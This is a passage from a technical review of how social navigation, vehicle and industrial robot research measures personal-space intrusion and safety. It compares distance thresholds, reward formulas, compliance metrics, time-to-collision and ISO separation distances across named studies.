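All the measures so far use the person's current position. A robot standing 1.2 m in front of a walking pedestrian is more likely to be in the way than one standing 1.2 m behind, but the distance is the same.

*SoNIC* (2024), a method for training robots to move through crowds, also checks where a prediction program expects each person to be. An intrusion occurs if either of these is true:

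- distance to the person's current position ≤ robot radius + person radius + 0.25 m
- distance to a predicted position ≤ robot radius + person radius + δ

All distances are measured between centres, but adding the two radii to the threshold gives the same result as measuring between surfaces. The second test uses the first two predicted steps. The margin δ allows for prediction errors. If the latest error was larger than the margin, the program widens the margin. Otherwise, the program narrows the margin by a ninth as much. The margin settles at a size that covers about 90% of errors, so people who change direction unpredictably get larger zones than people who walk steadily.

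Suppose the pedestrian walks at 1.3 m/s and the program predicts positions 0.25 and 0.5 seconds ahead. The second predicted position is 0.65 m further along the path. A robot 1.2 m in front of the pedestrian, measured between centres, is 0.55 m from that point. Two discs with 0.3 m radii would overlap at that distance, so this is an intrusion even before adding δ. A robot 1.2 m behind the pedestrian is 1.85 m from the same point, which is outside the zone unless δ is very large.

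*SoNIC* uses the depth of intrusions in training, not only whether they occur. At each step, the program measures the robot's deepest intrusion into any zone, and it adds up these depths over the episode. Training pushes the total towards a limit of about 0.16 m. Counting only current positions, the example pass totals 0.15 m, all of it from step 5. A robot could therefore pass one person at 10 cm in every episode and stay within the limit, provided it kept out of the predicted positions. Halving the length of a step would roughly double the total for the same pass.

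Predicted paths make the term "intrusion ratio" ambiguous. Kabir and Mysorewala define the intrusion time ratio as the number of time steps a robot takes to enter a person's future path. Taken literally, that is a length of time rather than a ratio, so they probably mean the share of steps in which the robot is on that path. Either quantity differs from the share of steps the robot spends near the person's current position, which can appear under the same name in a table of results.

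Wenzel and Probst propose a related measure that looks at both parties' movement. Let p be the smallest distance there would be between the two centres if both kept their present speed and direction. Then

conflict potential = max(0, 1 − p / (r₁ + r₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the two radii. The result is 1 on a perfectly head-on course and 0 if the bodies would miss each other. With the radii of personal spaces in place of bodies, it measures a predicted intrusion. Adding it up over time rewards a robot that moves aside early.

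They also calculate how much each agent's changes of speed and direction contributed to the reduction in conflict. Ordinary distance measures cannot separate the robot's contribution from the person's. In their simulations, the collision index and the time in personal space were the same whether the robot or the person made way.

### Thresholds in current studies

Hall's zones are the source of the 0.45 and 1.2 m thresholds, but not of every number in use. The 0.2 m "discomfort distance" is common in reinforcement learning. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Crowd-Robot Interaction*, used it in their CrowdNav simulator, following the reward formula of earlier work on collision avoidance. The robot receives 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.25 for a collision. If it comes within 0.2 m of someone without touching them, its reward for that step is

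−0.1 + d/2,

where d is the surface distance in metres. The loss grows from nothing at 20 cm to 0.1 just before contact. At 10 cm it is 0.05, or a twentieth of the reward for reaching the goal. The program uses the smallest distance during the whole step, so it also catches a close pass that happens between two records.

*End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues, 2026) uses the same threshold. It multiplies this penalty by the length of the time step, so that recording more often does not increase the total penalty for a close pass. Its tests, however, measure the time spent more than 0.5 m from people. A policy can therefore pass someone at 0.3 m without a closeness penalty in training but score lower for it in testing.

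*A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (2025) also trains with 0.2 m and tests with 0.5 m. Its "discomfort number" covers only cases in which the robot comes within 0.5 m of a person without colliding, so a robot that hit people instead of narrowly missing them would have a lower number.

| Threshold | Use | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | Penalty in training: Chen and colleagues, Van Der Meer and colleagues, *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* | Between surfaces |
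| 0.25 m | Limit on intrusions in training: *SoNIC* | Between surfaces, because the threshold includes both radii |
| 0.45 m | "Collision count" and penalty in training: *FLUX*. Time inside the zone: *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* | "Distance to the person", without reference points |
| 0.5 m | Time outside the zone: Vaglio and colleagues, Van Der Meer and colleagues, *SONG*. Close passes: *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* | Vaglio and colleagues measure their minimum distance from the edge of the shoe to the robot. The other definitions give no reference points |
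| 1.2 m | Time inside the zone and penalty in training: *FLUX* | "Distance to the person", without reference points |

The missing reference points matter most for the 0.45 and 0.5 m distances. Two bodies with 0.3 m radii touch when their centers are 0.6 m apart, so a zone of either size extends beyond the point of contact if distance is measured between surfaces, but not if it is measured between centers.

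### Two opposite meanings of "compliance"

Whether a high compliance score is good depends on the paper. Vaglio and colleagues, Van Der Meer and colleagues and *SONG* define "space compliance" as the share of steps in which the robot is at least about 0.5 m from everyone, so a high value is good. But *FLUX* and *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* define "social compliance" as the share of time the robot spends inside people's personal space, so a low value is good despite the name.

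The evaluation guidelines by Francis and colleagues recommend space compliance, which they define as the share of the trajectory with the "minimum distance to a human under a given threshold". With a 0.5 m threshold, they call it personal space compliance. Read literally, this measures the share of the trajectory inside the zone, so a robot that spent its whole trip 30 cm from someone would get the maximum score of 1. Given the metric's name, "under" is probably a slip for "over". The guidelines rightly ask researchers to report the threshold they used, but readers also need to know whether the score measures compliance or intrusion.

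Confusing the two meanings can reverse a conclusion. One of Van Der Meer and colleagues' policies has a space compliance of 90.1%, which means that the robot spent 9.9% of its time within 0.5 m of someone. *FLUX* has a social compliance of 4.4%, which is the share of time its robot spent within 1.2 m of someone. A reader who applied either definition to both papers would think that one of the robots was almost always too close to people. Even the 9.9% and 4.4% figures are not comparable, because the zones and crowds differ.

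Good compliance can also coexist with frequent collisions. *SONG* tested four navigation programs and five human operators, who steered the robot using its camera view. The simulated pedestrians followed fixed routes and did not react to the robot. These are the results for the easiest of three levels:

| Controller | Reached the goal | Hit a person | Failed after hitting obstacles | Steps at least 0.5 m from everyone |
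|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoMaD | 21.5% | 3.0% | 73.5% | 92.9% |
| NavDP | 12.5% | 47.5% | 39.5% | 96.9% |
| iPlanner | 15.0% | 45.0% | 40.0% | 87.6% |
| SocialNav | 19.0% | 53.5% | 27.5% | 87.5% |
| Human operators | 95.5% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 90.8% |

NavDP had the best compliance in the table but hit a person in nearly half of its episodes. The human operators rarely hit anyone, but their share of steps within 0.5 m of a person was about three times NavDP's. Using compliance as a proxy for physical safety would therefore rank NavDP above the human operators.

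The length of a step may explain part of this. *SONG* allows at most 200 steps per episode, yet NavDP's successful trips at the medium level took 121 seconds on average, so a step must last at least 0.6 seconds. The robot moves at up to 0.5 m/s and the pedestrians at up to 1 m/s, so a robot and a pedestrian approaching head-on can come 0.9 m closer in one step. If the program measures compliance at the same steps, a robot can go from outside the zone to a collision with no recorded step in between.

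As with the robot arms that froze, NoMaD's low rate of hitting people is probably in part a result of failing in other ways.

### A collision count that contains no collisions

*FLUX*, published in March 2026, introduces a navigation policy and DynBench, a benchmark for testing it. In DynBench's crowd test, the robot crosses an indoor space where 10 to 15 people are walking. People walk at 1.1 m/s and the robot is limited to 0.5 m/s, so they can overtake it and pass close by. Touching a person does not end an episode.

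DynBench's "collision count" is the average number of entries within 0.45 m per episode, listed in the results under the column heading "Coll." Although DynBench runs on a physics engine, it does not provide a separate count of contacts with people to compare with this figure.

The policy's training uses the same boundaries as the test. At each step, the robot loses the following amount for each person:

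- 0.5 points if d < 0.45 m
- 0.1 × (1.2 − d) / 0.75 points if d is at least 0.45 m but less than 1.2 m
- nothing if d is 1.2 m or more

The penalty jumps from 0.1 to 0.5 at 0.45 m and then stays the same until contact, so hitting someone incurs the same penalty as passing at 44 cm. The points between which distance is measured are unspecified, and the choice also has a large effect. The example pass would incur a total penalty of 2.69 if distance is measured between surfaces and 0.21 if it is measured between centres, compared with a bonus of 20 for reaching the goal.

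The results for the crowd test are as follows:

| Program | Reached the goal | "Collision count" | Time within 1.2 m | "Minimum distance" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DWA | 41.8% | 10 | 7.3% | 4.1 m |
| ViPlanner | 37.0% | 12 | 5.9% | 4.3 m |
| iPlanner | 35.3% | 13 | 6.3% | 4.3 m |
| FLUX | 64.0% | 16 | 4.4% | 4.0 m |
| Falcon | 13.8% | 17 | 4.2% | 3.6 m |
| DD-PPO | 1.5% | 18 | 4.3% | 3.4 m |
| NavDP | 59.3% | 21 | 5.5% | 3.5 m |

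It is unclear what the "collision count" measures. The definition and a note on units call it a number per episode, but the text reports that it fell "from 21% to 16%" between NavDP and FLUX. A percentage of episodes with at least one entry into the smaller zone seems more plausible, because a number per episode is hard to reconcile with the other columns. NavDP was within 1.2 m of someone for 5.5% of the time, which is at most 6.6 seconds of a 120-second episode, so 21 separate entries into the smaller zone would leave about 0.3 seconds for each. That could happen if the robot hovered at the boundary, or if the program counted steps instead of entries. The figure could mean 21 close approaches on every trip or at least one on about a fifth of trips, which is a large difference.

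The two zones also rank the programs very differently. DWA, the dynamic window approach, has the fewest "collisions" but spends the most time within 1.2 m of people. The three programs with the fewest "collisions" are also the three that spend the most time in this larger zone. This may be because they slow down or stop near people but seldom come very close, though the table is not enough to confirm this. An experimenter who reported only one column could make DWA look like either the safest program or the most intrusive.

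Failing to reach the goal can lower a robot's intrusion figure as well as its collision rate. DD-PPO spends only 4.3% of its time within 1.2 m of people, slightly less than FLUX, but it reaches the goal in only 1.5% of episodes. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* deals with this by calculating its social measures from successful episodes only. Doing the same here would leave too few episodes for a useful comparison, because DynBench has at most 600 test episodes for this task and DD-PPO would have succeeded in no more than nine of them.

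The policy in *FLUX* has the highest success rate in this test, but other programs do better on each of the other three metrics. *FLUX* nevertheless states that its policy performs best on all reported metrics. The final stage of training, which added the distance penalty, reduced the policy's time within 1.2 m from 5.8% to 4.4%. The "collision count" fell only from 17 to 16, although the penalty for entering the smaller zone was at least five times as high.

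## Safety zones for vehicles and moving machines

Most crowd simulators use the same distance thresholds at every machine speed. A 1.2 m zone is the same for a robot at walking pace and a car at 30 miles per hour, although only the robot has much chance of stopping within that distance. Researchers who work on vehicles and factory robots therefore often calculate safety zones from reaction times and braking, or measure the gap in seconds instead of metres.

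### Crash distance and escape distance

*Space Invaders* (Camara and Fox, 2021) models a pedestrian who wants to cross the road in front of an approaching car. If the car is very close, it cannot stop in time and the pedestrian cannot get clear. If it is far away, the pedestrian can finish crossing before it arrives, whatever the driver does. At distances in between, the pedestrian cannot get clear in time but the car can still stop, so only the car can prevent a collision. Camara and Fox call this region the trust zone, and the pedestrian's dependence on the car a "physical trust requirement". This requirement depends on positions and speeds, not on whether the pedestrian actually trusts the driver.

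The trust zone begins at the car's stopping distance:

crash distance = v × t_driver + v² / (2μg),

where v is the car's speed, t_driver the driver's reaction time, μ the coefficient of friction between tyres and road, and g the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 m/s²). The first term is the distance the car travels before the driver brakes, and the second is the braking distance.

The trust zone ends at the distance the car covers while the pedestrian reacts and crosses:

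escape distance = v × t_ped + v × w / v_ped,

where t_ped is the pedestrian's reaction time, w the width of the road and v_ped the walking speed. Camara and Fox use a 2 m road, a walking speed of 1.1 m/s, reaction times of 1 second for the driver and 1.5 seconds for the pedestrian, and a friction coefficient of 1.

| Speed of the car | Crash distance | Escape distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 m/s (walking pace) | 1.16 m | 3.65 m |
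| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 6.3 m | 16.6 m |
| 13.4 m/s (30 mph) | 22.6 m | 44.5 m |

A car travelling at 5 m/s that enters a 1.2 m zone around a pedestrian in its path reaches the pedestrian about a quarter of a second later, before the driver has touched the brake. Even if the driver reacted instantly, the car would need 1.28 m to stop. At 13.4 m/s, the car crosses the zone in 0.09 seconds, less than one 0.1-second simulation step. With these parameters, a car can stop within 1.2 m only at about 1.1 m/s or slower. For a 45 cm zone, the limit is 0.44 m/s, less than half the delivery robot's speed, though a robot may react faster than a driver.

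A fixed radius also produces false alarms. Cars often pass within 1.2 m of people on a pavement, and each pass would count as an intrusion even if the car stayed in its lane. A 22.6 m radius would make this worse, because it would include nearly everyone on both sides of the street. A zone based on stopping distance therefore makes sense only along the path the machine is about to take.

*Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) reports that cars in the CARLA simulator brake when something comes within a fixed distance, which is too late if a pedestrian enters the car's path at high speed.

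### The claim to explain Hall's zones

At walking pace, the model's two boundaries are very close to Hall's limits of 1.2 m for personal space and 3.6 m for social space. Camara and Fox argue that the model explains Hall's zones because personal space is the region where another person could no longer avoid bumping into you, and social space is the region where you depend on them to stop.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks. When the car moves at the pedestrian's own speed, the crossing term in the escape distance equals the road's width, which is assumed to be 2 m of the 3.65 m total. With a 3 m road, the escape distance would be 4.65 m. At the pedestrian's speed, the car covers nearly all of the crash distance while the driver is reacting, and a driver who took 1.5 seconds to react would have a crash distance of 1.71 m. Camara and Fox took several values from earlier research, but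 they set the pedestrian's reaction time slightly longer than the driver's, and they later describe both reaction times and the friction coefficient as "guessed". They also acknowledge that giving a walking person the friction of a car tyre is unrealistic.

*Extending Quantitative Proxemics and Trust to HRI* (2022) adapted the model to two people on foot. It dropped the braking term, on the grounds that a walker can stop at once, and replaced the road with the combined width of the two bodies. The new boundaries were 1.21 m and 3.59 m, within 1% of Hall's. The parameters were found "by optimisation", and the resulting body width was 1.19 m, about twice that of the discs in the delivery robot example. With both speeds fixed at 1.1 m/s, the reaction time sets the inner boundary and the body width sets the gap between the two boundaries. Two adjustable numbers can match almost any two targets,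 so the 1% error is little evidence that the theory is right.

| Version | Walking speed | Reaction times | Width to clear | How the other party stops | Inner and outer boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1.1 m/s | 1 s and 1.5 s | 2 m road | Tyre friction | 1.16 m and 3.65 m |
| 2022 | 1.1 m/s | 1.1 s for both | Two bodies, each 1.19 m wide | Instantly | 1.21 m and 3.59 m |
| 2025 | 1.4 m/s | 1 s for both | Two bodies, each 0.9 m wide | Braking at 5 m/s² | 1.6 m and 3.6 m in front, for one way of escaping |

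A better test would be to predict a distance that nobody had used to set the parameters. For a Nao robot walking at 0.3 m/s, the 2022 version gives boundaries of 0.15 m and 0.76 m. In the experiment by Lehmann and colleagues, people stopped an average of 0.48 m from a Nao, which is between the two boundaries but not close to either. That Nao was also standing still, and the formulas give zero for both distances when the robot is stationary. The same problem affects the comparison with Hall, because many of the people he observed were standing or sitting. The model may explain why people want more room around fast-moving objects, but not why two colleagues stand over a metre apart while they talk.

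### Zones that depend on which way a person faces

The 2021 version considers only paths that cross at right angles, so it cannot show whether the zones are circular. The 2022 version allows an approach from any direction, but its main results assume that the person can only walk straight ahead. Someone approached from directly in front or behind could then never get clear, and the escape distance becomes infinite. In *A kinematic model generates non-circular human proxemics zones* (2023), Camara and Fox added the time it takes to turn, but calculated only the outer boundary. If a person stops, turns to face across the other party's path and then walks clear, the escape distance grows by

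v × |π/2 − |θ|| / ω,

where v is the speed of the approaching party, θ the angle between the person's heading and the line to that party, and ω the turning speed in radians per second. At 1.1 m/s and 1 radian per second, this adds nothing when the other party approaches from the side. It adds 1.7 m when they approach from straight ahead or directly behind, which stretches the zone equally at the front and back. Other ways of escaping, such as walking in a curve, give different shapes. Camara and Fox conclude that the zone is generally larger in front and smaller behind.

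In *Modelling Proxemic Zone Shapes from Analytic and Simulated Motion Strategies* (2025), Camara and Fox calculated both boundaries and checked some of the shapes by simulation. For the person who stops and turns, they report an inner boundary of 1.6 m and an outer boundary of 3.6 m in front, against Hall's 1.2 m and 3.7 m. The outer boundary is the closer match, but it is doubtful because their approximate formula gives about 4.5 m with the listed parameters. The model fit best with reaction times near zero. They suggest that a person who has already noticed someone needs no further time to think. This is plausible, but it removes a term that made up most of the inner boundary in 2021.

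Camara and Fox also cite the Eindhoven passing experiments in support of an egg-shaped zone. Participants were least comfortable when the robot passed behind them, which suggests a zone with more room at the back. Camara and Fox propose that this comfort zone may be the inverse of one of Hall's zones. A simpler explanation is that someone who cannot see a robot behind them needs time to notice it and look round, but the model leaves this out because it assumes that people always know where the other party is. Camara and Fox list this assumption as a limitation, and they collected no new data that could settle the question.

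### How pedestrians behave near real vehicles

Camara and Fox compared the 2021 model with recordings of pedestrians and human-driven cars. They used 58 staged encounters from a Daimler dataset and 48 real encounters at a crossing, taken from inD, a set of drone recordings of German junctions. They set the lower end of the observed trust zone at the distance below which every pedestrian waited, and the upper end at the distance above which every pedestrian crossed.

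| Dataset | Average speed of cars | Trust zone from the formulas | Trust zone from behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daimler | 5.25 m/s | 7 to 15 m | 14 to 45 m |
| inD | 4.79 m/s | 6 to 17 m | 10 to 31 m |

Some pedestrians waited even when the car was two or three times as far away as they needed according to the formulas. Camara and Fox attribute the gap to their simplifications, including the use of average speeds. People probably also want a margin for error, which the model leaves out. The observed limits are imprecise, because a single bold or cautious person can set either one, and adding more people can only widen the zone. Even so, a designer should not expect people to feel safe whenever the car is far enough away to stop.

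Camara and Fox used the same recordings to estimate how much pedestrians dislike being near a car, measured in seconds of delay. They assumed that people cross when they mind the discomfort less than the wait, allowed for some random choices, and compared several curves. In both datasets the best fit was a hyperbola, in which doubling the distance halves the discomfort. That curve has no step at 1.2 m or anywhere else, so a zone with a sharp edge is at best a convenient simplification. The curve also does not account for speed, although Camara and Fox point out that someone may be comfortable 10 m from a car approaching at 1 m/s but not from one approaching at 10 m/s.

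There is less evidence about shared spaces, where cars and pedestrians mix without kerbs or lanes. Wang, Worrall and Hespanhol (2024), in *Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction in Shared Space*, studied 5.6 hours of video from a small electric car that a person drove around a Sydney campus at about 2 m/s. They recorded 304 reactions from individuals or groups. In 36% of these, people changed their path, and in 7% they stopped to give way. The percentages exclude people who ignored the car, so they do not show how often a passing car disturbs someone. Wang and colleagues classified what people did but did not measure how far away the car was.

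Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues (2021), in *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?*, surveyed 116 people about an automated golf cart in a shopping mall or airport. Most people who imagined being a pedestrian with the cart stuck behind them chose to move out of its way, often because being followed made them anxious or they feared being hit. Most who imagined being passengers wanted the cart to stay behind the pedestrian. The cart's top speed was 9.5 mph (4.2 m/s), at which Camara and Fox's formula gives a crash distance of just over 5 m. A cart following more closely than that at full speed could hit someone who suddenly stopped, so it would have to slow to the pedestrian's pace. The survey used sketches, so it cannot establish what following distance would feel safe.

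### Intrusions as a deliberate threat

Camara and Fox study personal space because they want automated vehicles to be able to intrude on it deliberately. During trials of automated minibuses in La Rochelle and Trikala, people stepped in front of the vehicles on purpose several times a day, knowing that they would stop. A vehicle that always gives way may make no progress in a crowd. Camara and Fox suggest that a little discomfort from a close approach could discourage people from blocking the vehicle, without it hitting anyone. A vehicle that did this successfully would be rated less safe by an intrusion count.

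In April 2026, Soni and Fox reported what they describe as the first test of the underlying game with people and a real automated vehicle. Twenty-seven participants each crossed the path of a small one-person car 20 times. The car was limited to 0.2 m/s and could slow down or keep going but not swerve. Participants had to place a foot on every floor tile, which slowed them to less than a third of their normal walking speed. A passenger held down a switch that stopped the car when released. After each crossing, the experimenter moved the car's starting point to make the next encounter closer.

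Of 5,773 recorded moments, 572 were conflicts, meaning the pedestrian and the car would have reached the crossing point at about the same time. The pedestrian eventually went first in 57% of these. Hardly any pedestrians had yielded 4 m from the crossing point, but if the car had not yielded first, almost all had by the time they reached it. The game predicted this pattern well until the last metre, where pedestrians yielded more often than it predicted.

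The best fit implied that participants treated a "crash" as no worse than a 3-second delay. The car's program used 100 seconds, and Soni and Fox would have expected millions of seconds for a real collision. This may be because participants knew the car was slow and the passenger could stop it. The passenger made three emergency stops, and all three participants involved said they had been testing the passenger's reactions.

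Soni and Fox acknowledge another explanation, that their single penalty may mix physical contact with mere closeness. If people disliked having the car near them but did not expect it to hit them, a penalty of a few seconds would be reasonable. The experiment cannot separate the two, so it does not show how much an intrusion alone bothers people. It also provides little evidence about faster vehicles, because at 0.2 m/s the crash distance is only 20 cm and the participants were right to think they were in little danger.

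### Time to collision

Traffic researchers usually measure closeness in time. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) traces time to collision to work by Hayward in 1972. For two parties on a collision course along one line,

time to collision = gap / closing speed.

Unlike a fixed radius, the zones in Camara and Fox's model grow with the car's speed. The escape distance is always 3.3 seconds of travel, whether the car is moving at 1 m/s or 13 m/s. The crash distance rises from 1.1 seconds of travel at walking pace to 1.7 seconds at 13.4 m/s, because braking distance increases with the square of speed.

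Time thresholds depend on their purpose. The Federal Highway Administration's conflict software has a default limit of 1.5 seconds. *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* uses 5 seconds to mark the start of an interaction, well before it becomes dangerous. Fewer than 40% of its simulated encounters became conflicts when either party moved slower than 1 m/s, but more than 80% did when both parties' speeds approached 3 to 3.5 m/s.

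A single time threshold still doesn't work equally well at every speed. At 5 m/s, a car 1.5 seconds from the pedestrian is 7.5 m away and can stop in time, because its stopping distance is 6.3 m (Camara and Fox). At 13.4 m/s it is 20.1 m away but needs 22.6 m. Some researchers therefore calculate how hard the vehicle would have to brake. With two seconds to collision and no delay before braking, a car at 5 m/s must decelerate at 1.25 m/s² to stop in time, and one at 20 m/s must decelerate at 5 m/s². *Occlusion-induced risk and interventions in pedestrian-autonomous truck interactions on multi-lane roads* (2026) recommends a measure of this kind, deceleration to safety time, which compares the braking a vehicle needs with the braking it can achieve, a comparison that matters particularly for trucks.

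Time to collision can make an ordinary stop look like a near miss. Suppose a driver approaches an occupied crossing at 10 m/s, brakes steadily at 3 m/s² and stops 2 m short of the pedestrian. While the car brakes, the time to collision falls to 1.15 seconds, below the 1.5-second limit, because the formula assumes that the car will keep its present speed. The measure can also miss real danger. A child standing on the kerb just outside the car's path is not on a collision course, so there is no time to collision until the child steps out.

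*HERMES* (2026), a program that predicts traffic conflicts, addresses both weaknesses. The paper notes that road users at junctions often turn, brake or give way, which breaks the assumption of constant speed and direction, and that small errors in position can change the result substantially. A 20 cm error in the child's position could determine whether the encounter counts.

### Post-encroachment time

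Post-encroachment time is the interval between one road user leaving the point where two paths cross and the other arriving there. If a pedestrian clears that point and a car reaches it 1.2 seconds later, the post-encroachment time is 1.2 seconds. The measure uses observed times, so it needs no forecast but can't be known until the encounter is over. *PRISA* (2026), a roadside system that monitors junctions with laser scanners, uses time to collision when one vehicle follows another. For crossing paths, it predicts post-encroachment time so that it can give a warning.

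The Federal Highway Administration's software has a default limit of 5 seconds for this measure, more than three times its limit for time to collision, so the two thresholds are not interchangeable. The value also depends on which part of a vehicle the program tracks. *Trajectory-based real-time pedestrian crash prediction at intersections* (2025) calculates it from one time stamp for each party. If the time stamp records when the middle of a 4.5 m car travelling at 5 m/s passes the point, the rear clears it 0.45 seconds later. When the car goes first, the true gap is therefore 0.45 seconds shorter than the calculated one.

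Post-encroachment time can completely fail to reflect the danger when a van brakes hard and stops two metres short of a child. If the driver then waits 10 seconds before moving off, the value is about 10 seconds, which suggests a very safe encounter. If the child runs back to the pavement, the two never pass through the same point, so there is no value. A driver who waits for a pedestrian to cross and moves off gently a second later produces a value of about one second, which suggests danger even though there was none.

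### The separation distance for industrial robots

Factory robots have had speed-dependent zones for years. Under speed and separation monitoring, a robot must slow down or stop before a person can reach it. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a typical arrangement with a laser scanner that monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot moves at full speed while both are clear, slows steadily as someone crosses the warning field, and stops when they enter the protective field. If this safeguard works, a high intrusion count means the robot was interrupted often, but doesn't necessarily mean that anyone was in danger.

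The protective separation distance is the smallest gap at which the robot can still stop in time. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give the usual rule as a limit on speed. Rearranged as a distance, it is

separation = v_h × (T + v/a) + v × T + v²/(2a) + C,

where v is the robot's speed, v_h the person's, T the robot's reaction time, a its braking rate and C a safety margin. The first term is the distance the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes. The next two are the robot's own reaction and braking distances, as in Camara and Fox's crash distance.

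Parma and colleagues tested a robot arm with a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, braking of 2.5 m/s² and a margin of 0.25 m. They assumed a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s.

| Robot's speed | Separation needed |
|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.70 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.94 m |
| 1 m/s | 1.48 m |
| 2 m/s | 2.87 m |

At the delivery robot's speed of 1 m/s, the distance is 1.48 m, more than three times the usual 45 cm zone. The person's movement, which Camara and Fox's crash distance leaves out, accounts for 0.88 m of this. With these values, a robot following the rule could not move at all with a person 45 cm away, because it needs 49 cm even when it has only just started moving.

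This much caution slows work considerably. In simulations lasting 15,000 seconds, an arm that followed the usual rule completed 41 laps of its task. An arm that predicted the person's movement and could swerve completed 994, but strayed from its planned path. A delivery robot on a busy pavement would similarly have to either stop constantly or use less pessimistic assumptions about pedestrians.

The rule came from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification published in 2016. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. The new edition includes much of the specification and puts the separation formulas in a normative annex, which makes them requirements. However, Part 1 of the standard excludes service robots that interact with the public, consumer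 products and applications involving mobile platforms. It therefore does not cover delivery robots, and the 1.48 m figure is only a useful comparison.

Older rules for fixed machines assume that only the person moves, which is not true for robots that walk or drive. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) uses ISO 13855, which sets how far a light curtain must be from a hazard. The distance is a fixed approach speed, 1.6 m/s for a walking person, multiplied by the machine's stopping time, plus an allowance for how far someone can reach in before the curtain detects them. A humanoid robot can also walk towards the curtain, so the two approach speeds add up. Its stopping time varies with its balance and where it is in its stride, so the designers had to use the longest stopping time they had measured.

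### Can the robot stop before the intimate zone?

Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025), in *FRESHR-GSI*, combine stopping distance with Hall's zones. Their generalized safety index (GSI) measures whether a mobile robot could stop before entering a person's intimate zone. For a robot and person heading straight for each other,

GSI = (d − v²/(2A) − 0.46) / (3.7 − 0.46),

where d is the distance between them in metres, v their closing speed and A the robot's maximum braking rate. The two constants are Hall's limits for intimate and social space. A score of 0 or less means that the robot is already in the intimate zone or can't stop before reaching it, and a score of 1 or more counts as fully safe.

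Suppose the delivery robot can brake at 2.5 m/s² and meets the pedestrian head-on. They approach each other at 2.3 m/s, so the braking term is 1.06 m and the score reaches zero when they are 1.52 m apart. A fixed 0.46 m zone would not register an intrusion until they were more than a metre closer.

The formula omits reaction time. A delay of 0.15 seconds would add about 35 cm to the distance at which the score reaches zero, and a slow vision system could add much more. The braking term also applies the robot's deceleration to the full closing speed, although braking slows only the robot. The robot stops in 0.4 seconds over 20 cm while the pedestrian walks another 52 cm, so the gap shrinks by 0.72 m, not the 1.06 m the formula gives. These two errors partly cancel here, but they would not do so for every robot. When a person walks up to a parked robot, the score still includes a braking distance.

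For people who are not directly ahead, Pandey and colleagues adjust the score:

directional GSI = 1 − (1 − GSI) × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the robot's heading and the person. This reduces false alarms about people to one side. But when someone is exactly beside the robot, cos θ is zero and the score is 1, whatever the distance. At the closest point of its 10 cm pass, the delivery robot would therefore count as fully safe, although a small sideways stumble could cause a collision.

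The index also depends heavily on accurate speed estimates. In simulated tests with a camera on the robot, the average error was 11.3% for distance and 16.6% for speed. Because the formula squares the speed, a 16.6% overestimate makes the braking term 36% too large. In the head-on example, that adds 38 cm, nearly the width of the intimate zone. A camera elsewhere in the room had smaller errors, 5.1% for distance and 9.6% for speed.

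With several people nearby, the index reflects only the person at greatest risk, because an average that included many distant people could mask one dangerous approach. To compare navigation programs, Pandey and colleagues average the scores over time. A planner designed to move considerately around people scored 0.73, while an ordinary planner that treats them as obstacles scored 0.82. They explain that the considerate planner can pass close to people without entering their intimate zone, whereas the ordinary one keeps further away. The paper gives no collision counts for either planner, so the scores do not show which would hit fewer people.

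## Whether intrusion counts agree with collisions and with people's judgements

Robots that intrude less should hit fewer people if intrusions are a good proxy for collisions, and should get better ratings from people if intrusions are a good proxy for their judgements. Both relationships should hold when the simulated pedestrians walk differently, because nobody knows exactly how real ones will react to a robot.

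### Whether less intrusive robots collide less

*Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling*, published in August 2026, reports both collision and intrusion counts for the same policies. The researchers trained two kinds of neural network, AttnGraph and MultiSoc, to steer a robot among 15 simulated pedestrians, and trained each kind with four rewards. The base reward covers only progress, arrival and collisions. The other three each add one term, for distance, closing speed or proxemics.

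They trained each combination three times and tested it over 100 episodes in two scenarios. In the circle scenario, pedestrians start on a circle and cross to the other side. In the corridor scenario, the pedestrians and the robot move along a corridor towards their goals.

| Network and reward | Circle: collision rate | Circle: time within 0.25 m | Corridor: collision rate | Corridor: time within 0.25 m |
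|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnGraph, base | 13% | 3.8% | 27% | 6.4% |
| AttnGraph, distance | 16% | 2.4% | 31% | 2.8% |
| AttnGraph, closing speed | 13% | 2.0% | 37% | 2.6% |
| AttnGraph, proxemics | 12% | 1.4% | 23% | 2.4% |
| MultiSoc, base | 11% | 3.5% | 38% | 5.1% |
| MultiSoc, distance | 16% | 3.2% | 33% | 4.6% |
| MultiSoc, closing speed | 13% | 3.7% | 19% | 4.9% |
| MultiSoc, proxemics | 10% | 2.3% | 20% | 4.2% |

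Compared with the base reward, the proxemic reward lowered both collision and intrusion counts for both networks in both scenarios. The two counts agreed less often among the other three rewards. Of the 12 pairs of these rewards within the same network and scenario, both counts favoured the same reward in four and opposite rewards in seven. The remaining pair had equal collision rates.

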